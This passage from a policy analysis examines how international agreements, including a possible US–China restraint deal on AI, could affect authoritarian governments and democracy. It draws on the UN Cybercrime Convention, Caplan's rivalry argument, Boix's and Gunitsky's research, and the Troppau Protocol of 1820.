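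The gains from trade can be large. Suppose two groups have to settle two questions. One group gives the first question 90 points of importance and the second 10, and the other group does the reverse. If they split the difference on both questions, each group gets 50 points, but if each decides the question it cares about more, each gets 90. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether such trade could bring about a very good future even if people never agree about morality.

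Threats can undo these gains. Suppose one group finds an easy way to do something that the other group values at minus 100 points. It threatens to go ahead unless the other group gives up half of the question it cares about. The victim has a strong reason to give in, because it then keeps 45 points, whereas it ends up with minus 10 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. The threatening group gains only 5 points if the victim gives in. A reputation for never giving in might deter such threats, but if others don't believe it, someone may carry out a threat to prove a point. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as one of the most serious obstacles to compromise. More capable technology makes the problem worse because it lets groups easily do a wider range of terrible things.

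Trade also fails when one side can take everything, or when a moral view rules out compromise. People who think blasphemy is intolerable anywhere will not be satisfied with banning it in half the world. Trade does nothing for views that none of the negotiators hold. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note on how an international AGI project should be governed, points out that most beings who matter morally belong to future generations, and that even a global democracy would not represent them.

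A sovereignty guarantee removes the important threat of one government overthrowing another, but not the threats a government makes against its own citizens. Some of those citizens may care deeply about religious freedom, but a government that bans their religion will not bargain for it. So a compromise among governments takes moral views into account only to the extent that the governments represent those views.

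### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

When two governments negotiate an agreement, each has a veto. In the United Nations, negotiators can outvote a government that dislikes a clause, but that government can then stay out of the treaty or reject parts of it. The recent UN Convention against Cybercrime shows how much this difference matters.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 already helped police in one country obtain electronic evidence from another. Russia helped draft it but never signed. A Russian official and a Russian academic argued in 2014 that its rules on cross-border investigations violate state sovereignty, according to OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals*. Russia then wrote a replacement. Meduza's August 2026 explainer *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* traces the first draft to a 2016 forum in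 St Petersburg under the auspices of the FSB, the Russian security service.

Russia presented a draft cybercrime convention to the UN in 2017. Two years later, it and 17 co-sponsors persuaded the General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee. The co-sponsors included China, Iran and North Korea, according to The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test*. Schjolberg's *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime* gives the vote as 79 to 60. The Lowy Institute noted that more countries voted against or abstained than voted in favor.

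Democracies that had opposed the project stayed to negotiate and changed it a great deal. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final list consists mostly of crimes such as hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. Iran repeatedly called for votes to delete a sentence saying that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Russia, India, Venezuela and about 20 other states backed the deletion but lost, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. India's position shows that democracies do not always support such clauses.

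The clause on sovereignty was less contentious. In the draft text kept by the Cyber Policy Portal, negotiators had already provisionally agreed that parties must respect sovereign equality and "non-intervention in the domestic affairs of other States". An earlier United Nations draft has the same wording. UN treaties against organised crime and corruption contain nearly identical language, so the clause was hardly a victory for authoritarian governments.

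Critics of the convention have more reason to worry about its rules on evidence. Parties agree to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each government decides what it punishes that heavily, so a state that can jail people for five years for insulting its president may ask another country for a critic's messages. The other country can refuse if it suspects political persecution, but it doesn't have to. The convention therefore offers governments international help in enforcing whatever values they have put into their criminal law, even if it doesn't endorse censorship itself.

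*The Hanoi Convention* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, makes the strongest criticism, calling the treaty Russia's blueprint for an authoritarian internet. That describes what Russia proposed better than it describes the adopted text. Lawfare more accurately judges that Russia succeeded politically when the General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, but has done far less well on substance. Meduza notes that the duty to be able to intercept traffic applies to individual requests, not to everyone's communications, and that the Budapest Convention already had a similar duty.

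A government can have good reasons to sign a treaty that authoritarian states also like. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) mentions ransomware attacks that have forced hospitals to suspend services, and argues that ordinary legal assistance is too slow to secure evidence that a criminal can delete with one click. The UN cybercrime convention sets up a network of contacts available day and night. Many poorer countries also see it as a way to get training and better laws, according to GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime.

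In October 2025, 72 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States did not sign, and the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. Diario Libre put the total at 95 signatures in early November 2026. Only three states had ratified the convention, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

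The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all authoritarian. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, in the Dutch government's treaty register (the Verdragenbank), lists their conditions. Qatar rejected three articles because they contradict Islamic law and the country's "social and cultural values". Those articles deal with child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Qatar may well punish such acts under its own laws, but other parties cannot hold it to the treaty's provisions on them. All three states also refused to be bound by the paragraph that lets a party take a dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* had suggested that this paragraph could one day bring Russia before the court over its cyber operations.

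Russia still wants to add offences that it failed to get into the UN Cybercrime Convention. Talks on an additional protocol start in Vienna in January 2027, according to a Russian foreign ministry official quoted in РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with the help of AI, which would cover a good deal of dissent in a country where officials decide what is false.

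The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and they have time because the convention needs at least 60 parties before its conference of parties can consider adopting a protocol. States that dislike the protocol can decline to join it. But governments disagree about who may attend the conference. Anjum and Abdalla describe proposals to limit what outside organisations may say there about particular countries. Without those organisations, delegates would hear less about how governments use the treaty.

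### What authoritarian governments want from international law

Much of international law serves any kind of government, but in "Authoritarian International Law?" (2020), Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, identifies a growing body of rules and institutions that help authoritarian governments survive. These governments have long invoked sovereignty to deflect criticism, and Ginsburg finds that they now also help one another against their opponents. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001, commits its members to fight "terrorism, separatism and extremism", terms broad enough to include peaceful opposition.

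Such norms protect the government of the day rather than the population, leave crimes vaguely defined or let each state define them, and make it easier to pursue critics who have gone abroad. They also leave disputes to negotiation between governments, whereas democracies make more use of international courts. The Cybercrime Convention only partly fits this pattern. Its evidence rules could help governments pursue critics abroad, but it also has a human rights clause and a provision for taking disputes to court. The first three parties rejected that provision, which fits Ginsburg's account, but three cases are weak evidence, and the United States often rejects such clauses too.

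Technical standards can carry values with much less public argument. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. The agency's standards are voluntary, but countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. Critics objected that the drafts went beyond technical matters to recommend uses for the technology, and that hardly any experts on privacy or human rights attended the meetings.

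A common format for images of faces is harmless in itself and can keep a city from being tied to a single supplier. But a standard written around police watch-lists makes it easy to search for a suspect or a protester, and includes little about deleting the records afterwards. A government that buys equipment built to that standard gets those priorities too. The standard makes such searches easier but not compulsory, since the government can still pass a strict privacy law.

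China's proposals on AI are broader. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights for all countries regardless of their social system, and human control over AI. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented the organization partly as a way to share AI with poorer countries.

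Most democracies could accept much of this. A rule against interference would protect their elections from fake content made abroad, but it would also let China complain about an American chatbot that answers questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. "Equal rights regardless of social system" likewise protects small countries from bullying, but also protects governments from being judged by how they treat their people. The proposals are too general to show which interpretation would prevail. The organisation's rules would be more informative, such as those on whether independent groups may speak at its meetings and whether anyone outside a government can challenge how that government uses AI.

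### What a global vote would choose

Forethought's note on world government prefers a coalition of democracies to a global vote on how to govern advanced AI, although a global vote could bypass governments that represent their populations badly. One reason is that the United States would be unlikely to accept such a vote. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. It puts the figure at 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

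The survey is almost certainly one that the Pew Research Center carried out in spring 2023, because the countries that Forethought lists in a footnote match Pew's. But Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31% across countries, with support ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% figure does not appear in the article.

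Forethought probably weighted each country by its population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it alone would contribute roughly 35 of the 64 percentage points, and support across the other 23 countries combined would be about 49%. A population-weighted figure is right for a vote in which every person counts equally, but it is a poor guide to what people in a typical country think.

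Neither figure shows that the world would vote for a dictator. Pew asked whether each system would be a good way to govern, and respondents could approve of several. According to Re: Russia, a median of 77% in the same survey approved of representative democracy, compared with 26% for a strong leader and 15% for military rule. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, the share who proposed replacing it reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. Pew also didn't ask about a world government, and its 24 countries did not include China or Russia.

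The survey does give some reason for concern about checks on power. Pew described the strong leader as one who could decide "without interference from parliament or the courts", and many people who like democracy apparently don't mind that. A global electorate might therefore elect a world leader and give that leader too much freedom. But a smaller coalition raises the same worry. Balachandran, in *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism*, gives the American figure as 32%, slightly above the median, and Pew found 38% among Americans under 30.

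Forethought's better argument for a coalition is that several governments can restrain one another. It supposes there is a 20% chance that any given democracy has a leader with authoritarian impulses. If four such leaders had to act together to take over the project, the chance would be 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This assumes that the countries' risks are independent, but a war or an economic crisis could push all of them toward authoritarianism. If there were a 5% chance of a shock that corrupted every government, adding members could not bring the risk below 5%.

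The result also depends on how the coalition counts votes. Forethought recommends fixed votes weighted by country, so that nobody can gain power by rapidly increasing their population once AGI makes that possible. If the United States insisted on more than half of those votes and a simple majority could change the rules, one leader could take over alone, and the risk would return to 20%.

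## How rivalry between states affects their politics and morals

A coalition of governments is safer than a single government because its members can restrain one another. Bryan Caplan thinks rival states restrain one another even without an agreement, because free and prosperous countries discourage the people who run totalitarian ones. If he is right, an agreement that ended the rivalry could do harm even if none of its terms were harmful on their own.

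### Why totalitarian leaders lose their nerve

Caplan summarised his argument in a post on Econlib (2005), three years before his chapter on totalitarianism appeared. It runs as follows:

1. Totalitarian regimes have ended in two ways. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders took over.
2. New leaders soften partly because they know that people in freer countries live better, and so they lose faith in their own system.
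3. A regime could shield its future leaders from that knowledge by cutting off contact with other countries, but it would then fall dangerously behind them.
4. As long as freer rivals exist, a totalitarian regime therefore risks either disillusioned successors or defeat.
5. A totalitarian world government would run neither risk, so it could last.

The argument supports a narrower claim than Caplan's general warning against world government, because the dilemma disappears only when no freer country is left. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that this could happen even in a world of many governments, if all of them were totalitarian. A treaty between the United States and China would leave both countries in place, and their officials would still know everything they now know about each other.

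The collapse of the Soviet Union fits the argument fairly well. According to ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, the Soviets had already lost a sixty-year competition with the West when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. But losing it did not force him to give up power. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2010) that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and kept control. If so, rivalry brought the regime down only by making its leaders doubt it. North Korea has fallen much further behind South Korea than the Soviet Union fell behind the West, but the Kim family has ruled it since 1948.

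Nuclear weapons help the Kims stay in power in North Korea because, as Caplan observed in a 2021 post on Econlib, nobody invades a nuclear power, however backward it becomes. In his argument, disillusioned successors are therefore the only remaining source of change in nuclear-armed states such as China.

Caplan has also explained why later leaders might be softer even without rival states. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he suggested that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, while stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who outnumber the believers after two generations. Later leaders of a totalitarian world government would presumably be softer too. They might not know what to reform towards if no free country existed, but they would be less likely to kill on a large scale to stay in power. We can't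 use the Soviet case to tell the two explanations apart, because Gorbachev was both a later leader and well aware of Western prosperity.

China is a difficult case for both. Its ageing revolutionaries crushed the protests of 1989, as Caplan's account of generations would predict. But Xi Jinping, who was born after the revolution, has tightened the Communist Party's control since 2012, even though his country has traded with the West for decades and sent millions of students to foreign universities. In a speech that leaked soon after he took over, he blamed the Soviet collapse on weakened convictions and complained that nobody there had been man enough to resist. Caplan worried in 2005 that future totalitarians might learn from history, and Xi, like Caplan, evidently studied the Soviet collapse.

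Ten of the fifteen communist regimes that existed in the late 1980s had collapsed by 1991. These collapses support Caplan's argument less than their number suggests, because most of the ten regimes depended on Moscow and fell when it stopped protecting them. Of the five that survived, China and Vietnam avoided his dilemma by importing foreign technology and investment without allowing rival parties.

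Rivalry can also strengthen a totalitarian regime. In the 2021 post, Caplan argued that such regimes keep power by making their subjects fear vicious foreign enemies. He even doubted that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger the regimes, and attributed the ban on it to paranoia. This is compatible with his succession argument, which concerns the elite rather than ordinary citizens. But the two views imply that the same foreign rival discourages the leaders and rallies the population behind them, and Caplan gives no reason to expect the first effect to outweigh the second.

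### Reform after a lost war

The best evidence that rivalry produces reform comes from states that lost wars. In October 1806 Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt, and the peace treaty of 1807 took away territory holding about half of Prussia's population. The king's ministers then announced an end to hereditary serfdom, gave towns elected councils and granted citizenship to most Prussian Jews. They did this partly for military reasons, because they thought French citizens had fought with more conviction than Prussian serfs and that Prussia needed citizens too.

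King Frederick William III also promised a constitution, in 1810 and again in May 1815. Napoleon lost at Waterloo a few weeks later, and the king never kept his promise. Prussia got a constitution only after the revolution of 1848. This case fits the relief argument very well, because political reform stalled once the foreign threat had gone and the victorious monarchs had begun to cooperate.

Russia followed a similar course after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Five years later Alexander II freed about 23 million privately owned serfs. The historian Alfred Rieber argued that military needs were decisive. A serf who joined the army became free, so the state could not train large numbers of men for a few years and then send them back to their villages as a reserve. It had to keep a huge, expensive standing army instead. Other historians emphasise the fear of peasant revolt, which Alexander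 mentioned to the Moscow nobility in 1856. His father had already set up several secret committees on serfdom, so defeat probably brought forward a reform that officials had been discussing for decades.

Both rulers changed what they thought had lost them the war but kept supreme power. Alexander also gave Russia elected local councils and jury trials, but no national parliament. His grandson Nicholas II conceded one in 1905, during a revolution that broke out while Russia was losing a war to Japan. He then took back much of its power. Losing a war doesn't always lead to reform. Saddam Hussein crushed the uprisings that followed his defeat in Kuwait in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

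These cases may be a poor guide to today's great powers, because nobody can defeat a nuclear-armed China as Napoleon defeated Prussia. A large lead in AI might make such a defeat possible again, for example by letting one side disable the other's nuclear forces. A restraint agreement would remove that threat and any reforms that fear of it might bring. But the threat might not lead to reform anyway. Prussia's reformers freed the serfs because they needed willing soldiers, while a government racing to build AI may feel that it needs only chips, electricity and a few thousand contented engineers.

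### The Cold War and American civil rights

Democracies also change under pressure from rivals. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak used diplomatic files and foreign newspapers to show how racial segregation embarrassed the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted the support of newly independent states in Asia and Africa, whose newspapers reported American lynchings and segregated schools. In 1958 a black man named Jimmy Wilson faced execution in Alabama for stealing less than two dollars. People around the world protested, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the governor about the protests, and the governor spared Wilson's life.

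Federal lawyers made a similar point in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. They argued in their brief that racial discrimination supplied material for communist propaganda. After the ruling, the government's broadcaster Voice of America quickly spread the news abroad.

In Dudziak's account, the Cold War was one of several causes of civil rights reform. Black Americans organised the boycotts, marches and lawsuits, and Cold War rivalry gave the federal government a selfish reason to respond. The rivalry also limited what activists could ask for. The State Department withdrew the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism abroad, and anti-communists treated demands for economic equality as subversive. Officials who worried mainly about their country's image had less reason to act once it improved.

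This kind of pressure works only when both rivals want the support of foreign audiences and critics can reach those audiences. A cap on AI training would not affect either condition, but a broad sovereignty guarantee might if governments promised to stop publicising one another's abuses. Both the United States and China would then lose a source of moral correction.

### Waves of democracy after a victory

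The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in a 2014 article, "From Shocks to Waves", and in his book *Aftershocks* (2017) that sudden changes in the relative power of the leading states, which he calls hegemonic shocks, set off waves of regime change in other countries. The rising power can impose its institutions by force, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the countries they occupied after 1945. It can offer trade, aid and protection to governments that adopt them. Other countries may also copy a system that appears to be winning. In Gunitsky's statistical tests, shifts in relative power helped to predict regime change even after he controlled for domestic conditions.

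The winning system has not always been democratic. New democracies appeared across Europe after the First World War, but the Great Depression then discredited democracy while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union seemed to be recovering or growing. Many countries turned to fascism or admired Soviet planning. The Allied victory in 1945 spread both democracy and communism, and the Soviet collapse brought another democratic wave. Gunitsky found that these waves tend to recede, because a shock leads countries to attempt reforms that their own politics can't sustain for long.

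Only four shocks produced these waves, so nobody can be confident that the next will resemble them. But these four cast doubt on the claim that rivalry generally makes states freer. Competition spreads the institutions of whichever country appears to be winning, and it helped democracy in 1918, 1945 and 1991 because democracies were on the winning side.

Surprisingly few dictatorships became democracies during the Cold War. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, counts 70 countries that were not democracies in 1960. By 1990, 54 of them were still under authoritarian rule. Of the 16 that had become democracies, five did so directly after the Soviet collapse, so only 11 of the 70, or 16%, had democratised in three decades of superpower competition. By the end of the century, almost two-thirds of all countries were democratic. Caplan could reply that the rivalry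 made this later wave of democratisation possible by exhausting the Soviet Union. That may well be true, but it means that rivalry weakened one of the main competitors while helping to keep dictatorships in place elsewhere.

### How great powers treat smaller states

Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, attributes the stalemate to what great powers want from their allies. A great power can send money, weapons or troops to one faction in a smaller country, and its choice depends partly on whether a rival could gain any ally it loses.

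| Relations among the great powers | Example | What they do in smaller states |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian powers dominate | The Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia, 1815–48 | Crush liberal revolts |
| A democratic power dominates | The United States after 1991 | Usually support democracy |
| A democratic bloc competes with an authoritarian one | The Cold War | Back friendly governments, including dictatorships |
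| Alliances mix democracies and autocracies | Much of Europe after the Crimean War | Mostly leave other regimes alone |

During the Cold War, the United States often preferred dictators in poor countries because a free election might have brought to power a revolutionary government that the Soviet Union would have welcomed as an ally. It could more safely support elections in richer countries, where democracy was more likely to be stable. Boix cites South Korea, where the United States backed the authoritarian government in the crisis of 1979–80 because it feared another Iran, then strongly supported the transition to democracy in 1987.

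His figures on income fit this account. Between 1850 and 1940, at least 86% of countries with an income per head above $4,000 (in 1996 dollars) were democratic. From 1945 through the decade after the Cold War, democracies were a majority only above $5,500, and reached 80% only above $10,000. But the two periods also include different countries. The rich countries of 1900 were mostly in Western Europe or settled by Europeans, while the later figures include oil states and former colonies.

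Boix also finds that income itself affects democracy. He compared sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000 in a regression that controlled for each country's lasting traits, its earlier level of democracy and events that affected every country in the same period. A 10% rise in income per head eventually raised a country's democracy score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Growth had little further effect in countries that were already rich and democratic. This challenges the part of the relief argument that dismisses trade and other benefits of cooperation, although the effect is small and China has remained authoritarian while becoming far richer.

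The share of liberal democracies was highest when democratic powers dominated the world and lowest when authoritarian powers did. Other explanations are possible, because the comparison rests on one period of authoritarian dominance, under the Holy Alliance, and one of democratic dominance, under the United States. Most countries were poor in the early nineteenth century, and hardly any had yet tried giving most men the vote. Still, Boix's evidence fits Gunitsky's. Democracy abroad has done best when a democratic power was unchallenged, less well when rival powers were equally matched, and worst when an autocratic power was unchallenged.

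The table also helps show what to fear from an agreement between the United States and China. If the two countries divided the world and helped each other against revolutions, they would resemble the Holy Alliance, whose members pledged in 1820 to bring rebellious states back into line "by arms" if necessary. An agreement to restrain AI would more likely resemble the mixed alliances after the Crimean War, in which a democracy avoided questioning its partner's form of government. Democracy still spread in those decades as countries grew richer, though foreign help accounted for less of the spread. Boix expects development to have its full effect on democracy in such a world, because no great power spends much to stop it.

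Research on foreign aid supports the claim that rivalry protected dictators. Donors can threaten to cut aid unless a government reforms, but the threat is not credible if the donor fears losing an ally to its enemy. An earlier study had found that aid made sub-Saharan African countries slightly more democratic between 1975 and 1997. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) reanalysed the data, separating the Cold War years from those that followed, and found the effect only in the later years.

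Sarah Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) reaches a similar result for authoritarian countries more generally, from 1973 to 2010. On average, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, but strategically important dictatorships could still use aid to resist change afterwards. Neither study can rule out that something else about the 1990s made the difference, such as the end of Soviet aid or the example of Eastern Europe. But both make it hard to believe that great-power rivalry reliably puts pressure on authoritarian governments, which can refuse the demands of two powers competing for their support.

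### Threatened borders

Some rivalries concentrate power more directly. The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that threats to a country's land do the most harm to domestic freedom. When a neighbour claims part of that land, the government raises a large army to defend it. Citizens and opposition parties rally behind the leader, who can use their support to weaken the legislature and use the army to suppress anyone who still objects. Once the neighbours settle the border, the government has less excuse to do either.

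Gibler tested part of this in a 2007 article that compared pairs of states between 1946 and 1999. Democracies rarely fight each other, but when Gibler accounted for how stable a border was likely to be, based on features such as terrain and colonial history, democracy no longer had a separate effect on peace. He took this as a sign that settled borders produce both peace and democracy. In 2010 he and Jaroslav Tir found that states were more likely to become democratic after transferring territory peacefully.

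The direction of causation is harder to establish than Gibler suggests, because a government that already plans to liberalise may be more willing to give up land. Terrain and colonial history are also only indirect measures of whether people feel threatened. Still, his argument explains why rivalry with a distant competitor might encourage reform while a border dispute encourages obedience.

The rivalry between the United States and China is a mixture of the two. The countries share no border, but China claims Taiwan, which the United States arms. An AI treaty would not settle that dispute, so Chinese citizens would still have a reason to rally behind their government.

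### How competition wears values away

Even if rivalry helps people replace bad values with better ones, it can also destroy good ones. Suppose two countries are equally rich, but one protects an ideal, such as generous leisure for everyone, that lowers its yearly growth from 2% to 1.5%. After a century its economy is 61% the size of its rival's, and after 500 years it is 9%. Unless the rival leaves it alone, the country has to abandon the ideal or risk being defeated by a country that never held it.

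Rivalry between states could lead to what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers usually won because there were more of them. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years almost everyone farmed, and no one could have negotiated a worldwide agreement to prevent it.

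Competition could change what people value as well as how they live. Assadi imagines an economy run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The versions that worked hardest would get the most jobs and make the most copies, while those that spent time on anything else would gradually disappear. Even if the survivors later agreed to stop competing, they would choose the future according to values shaped by competition.

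Modern countries keep many inefficient practices, and Assadi offers the heavy restriction of nuclear power as a possible example. He gives two reasons why this may not last. Countries can now act on ideals because they are wealthy, but population growth could eventually use up that wealth if economic growth reaches a limit. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every practice that is inefficient at a given stage, but competition would have time to do so if progress slowed.

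Assadi sees only three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their rivals. If competition would certainly prevail without any of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. For that chance to be below 1%, each would need about a 79% chance of succeeding.

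Competition between states may not override people's ideals, since people have kept constitutions and religions for centuries with only weak coordination, even when these put them at a disadvantage. Freedom may not be a disadvantage at all. Caplan assumes that freer countries tend to outperform totalitarian ones, in which case competition selects for freedom. This held when the economy relied on educated people with ideas of their own. If machines did most of the work, a government that consulted its population might fall behind, and competition would begin to select against freedom.

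Critics of cooperation fear world government and strong coordination, so someone who wants to avoid both tyranny and the erosion of values has to accept some risk of each. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) lists both robust totalitarianism and "value erosion from competition" among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. In value erosion, rivals repeatedly have to choose between what they value and what will keep them in the race. Assadi warns that attempts to stop the erosion could increase other risks. He also leaves open whether a future that nobody chose would be bad, since competition might produce something that people would have liked.

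### What an agreement on AI would leave in place

Rivalry has helped freedom most when the other side's leaders could see that freer countries were more successful, when rulers needed willing soldiers, and when two powers wanted the same foreign public to think well of them. It has encouraged repression when a neighbour threatened a country's territory, when great powers competed for the loyalty of dictators, and when an authoritarian country seemed to be winning.

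A narrow restraint agreement on AI would leave most of the helpful pressure in place. Chinese officials could still see how Americans live, and African newspapers could still report on both countries. The agreement would remove the fear of sudden defeat by a rival with much better AI. The precedents suggest that this fear could lead to some reform, but that a government would reform its laboratories and armed forces before its elections, and might tighten its control over the population in the meantime.

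The agreement would matter more if AI came to drive most economic growth. A strict cap could then hide the difference in performance between free and unfree countries in the one field where everyone was looking for it. That would be a loss if the freer country would otherwise have won. If China would have won, the cap would spare other countries the temptation to copy it, as many copied the dictatorships of the 1930s.

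## How agreements help authoritarian governments survive

A cap on AI training would leave China's leaders facing most of the rivalry they face now. But an agreement can also help an authoritarian government directly, by giving it money, respectability or soldiers. The great powers of Europe openly gave such help after they defeated Napoleon, through the same meetings that kept them from fighting one another.

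### The Troppau Protocol

In July 1820 a revolt in Naples forced King Ferdinand I of the Two Sicilies to accept a constitution. By then the powers that had beaten Napoleon were used to settling disputes at congresses, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. In October the emperors of Austria and Russia met the crown prince of Prussia at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia. The tsar, who had once sympathised with liberals, told the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, that he deplored everything he had said and done between 1814 and 1818.

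The three monarchies signed the Troppau Protocol on 19 November. It excluded from the European alliance any state where a revolution had changed the government in a way that threatened other states, until that state could guarantee order. If the danger was immediate, the powers would bring the state back by peaceful means or by force. At the next congress, in Laibach (now Ljubljana), they authorised Austria to intervene in Naples. The Austrian army defeated the Neapolitans in March 1821 and restored Ferdinand's absolute power. After another congress, at Verona in 1822, France invaded Spain with the approval of the three monarchies and restored the absolute power of the Spanish king, who ruled without a constitution until he died in 1833.

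Peace among the great powers made these invasions easier. Austria could send its army to southern Italy without worrying that France or Russia would attack it or defend the Neapolitan constitution. A state could help to keep the peace without joining in the repression. Britain belonged to the Concert and did not protect Naples or Spain, but it refused to sign the protocol. Opposition politicians in Britain complained that, read literally, the protocol would let Russia or Austria invade England over its misrule of Ireland.

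The great powers avoided war with one another until 1854, but their common front against revolution weakened much sooner. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Russia opposed revolution but sympathized with its fellow Orthodox Christians. In 1826 it agreed with Britain on a settlement for the Greeks. Nobody invaded France when Parisians overthrew their king in 1830. The three eastern monarchies kept helping one another, and in 1849 a Russian army crushed the Hungarian revolt against Austria. Their partnership broke up during the Crimean War, when Austria threatened to join Russia's enemies.

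The pledge made at Troppau therefore lasted about a third of a century. It ended because the monarchies quarrelled over the Ottoman Empire, not because they had changed their minds about constitutions. By then the peace had ended too. Anyone in 1850 who wanted the monarchies to stop rescuing one another had to hope for a war between them or a successful revolution in one.

### Five kinds of help

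Governments seldom promise so openly to suppress revolutions today, but authoritarian ones still help one another, often through regional organisations. In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, Cottiero and Haggard (2022) recorded what 29 of these organisations had promised or done. Each organisation's members, on average, never reached V-Dem's threshold for an electoral democracy.

| Kind of help | What Cottiero and Haggard counted | Organisations (of 29) |
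|---|---|---|
| Recognition that rulers can display at home | Treaties that make stability a goal | 27 |
| | Treaties that promise non-interference | 18 |
| Money and technology | Grants or loans to members | 19 |
| Help against opponents abroad | Agreements on police cooperation | 24 |
| | Agreements against terrorism | 23 |
| Friendly election monitoring | Any election observers sent to a member | 20 |
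| Armed rescue | Any military intervention in a member state | 12 |

The counts include some harmless activity. A treaty that mentions only economic stability is enough to count in the first row, and some election observers are honest. The counts also don't show that dictatorships cooperate in these ways more than democracies do, because Cottiero and Haggard coded only organisations with mostly authoritarian members. The European Union, for example, gives out far more money than most of the 29 organisations, and its members' police forces also work closely together. Individual cases are better evidence of what rulers do with the help.

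Recognition requires almost nothing of the giver. In April 2021, while other governments were criticising China's treatment of the Uyghurs, the secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation toured Xinjiang. He then said on Chinese state television that the accusations of abuse were false, and in one segment he appeared to be reading from a teleprompter. People may take such praise more seriously than it deserves because these regional organisations look respectable. According to *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, most regional organisations created by autocrats have a standard programme of economic integration, based mainly on the European Union's.

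Regional organisations can give rulers money when they need it. In March 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six monarchies, promised Bahrain and Oman at least $10 billion each over ten years for housing and infrastructure. Democracies sometimes fund regional organisations too. IGAD, an organisation of eight countries in the Horn of Africa, gets 80% of its $40 million annual budget from donors that include the United States and the European Union. Rulers get technology such as surveillance AI more often through ordinary exports than through agreements between governments.

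When governments help each other against opponents abroad, those opponents have a harder time finding somewhere safe. In 2010 a representative of the World Uyghur Congress, which China calls a terrorist group, tried to enter Kyrgyzstan and learned that he was on a list of banned people. He went on to Kazakhstan, where officials detained him and told him that no member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation would let him in.

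Friendly election monitors can weaken foreign criticism. Joseph Kabila claimed victory in the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2011 election, although local observers called the vote fraudulent. The United States and the European Union also questioned the result, but softened their criticism after five African organisations jointly declared themselves satisfied. A year later, observers from two African organisations called a parliamentary election in the neighbouring Republic of Congo "free, transparent and credible", although police had fired live rounds at supporters of an opposition candidate.

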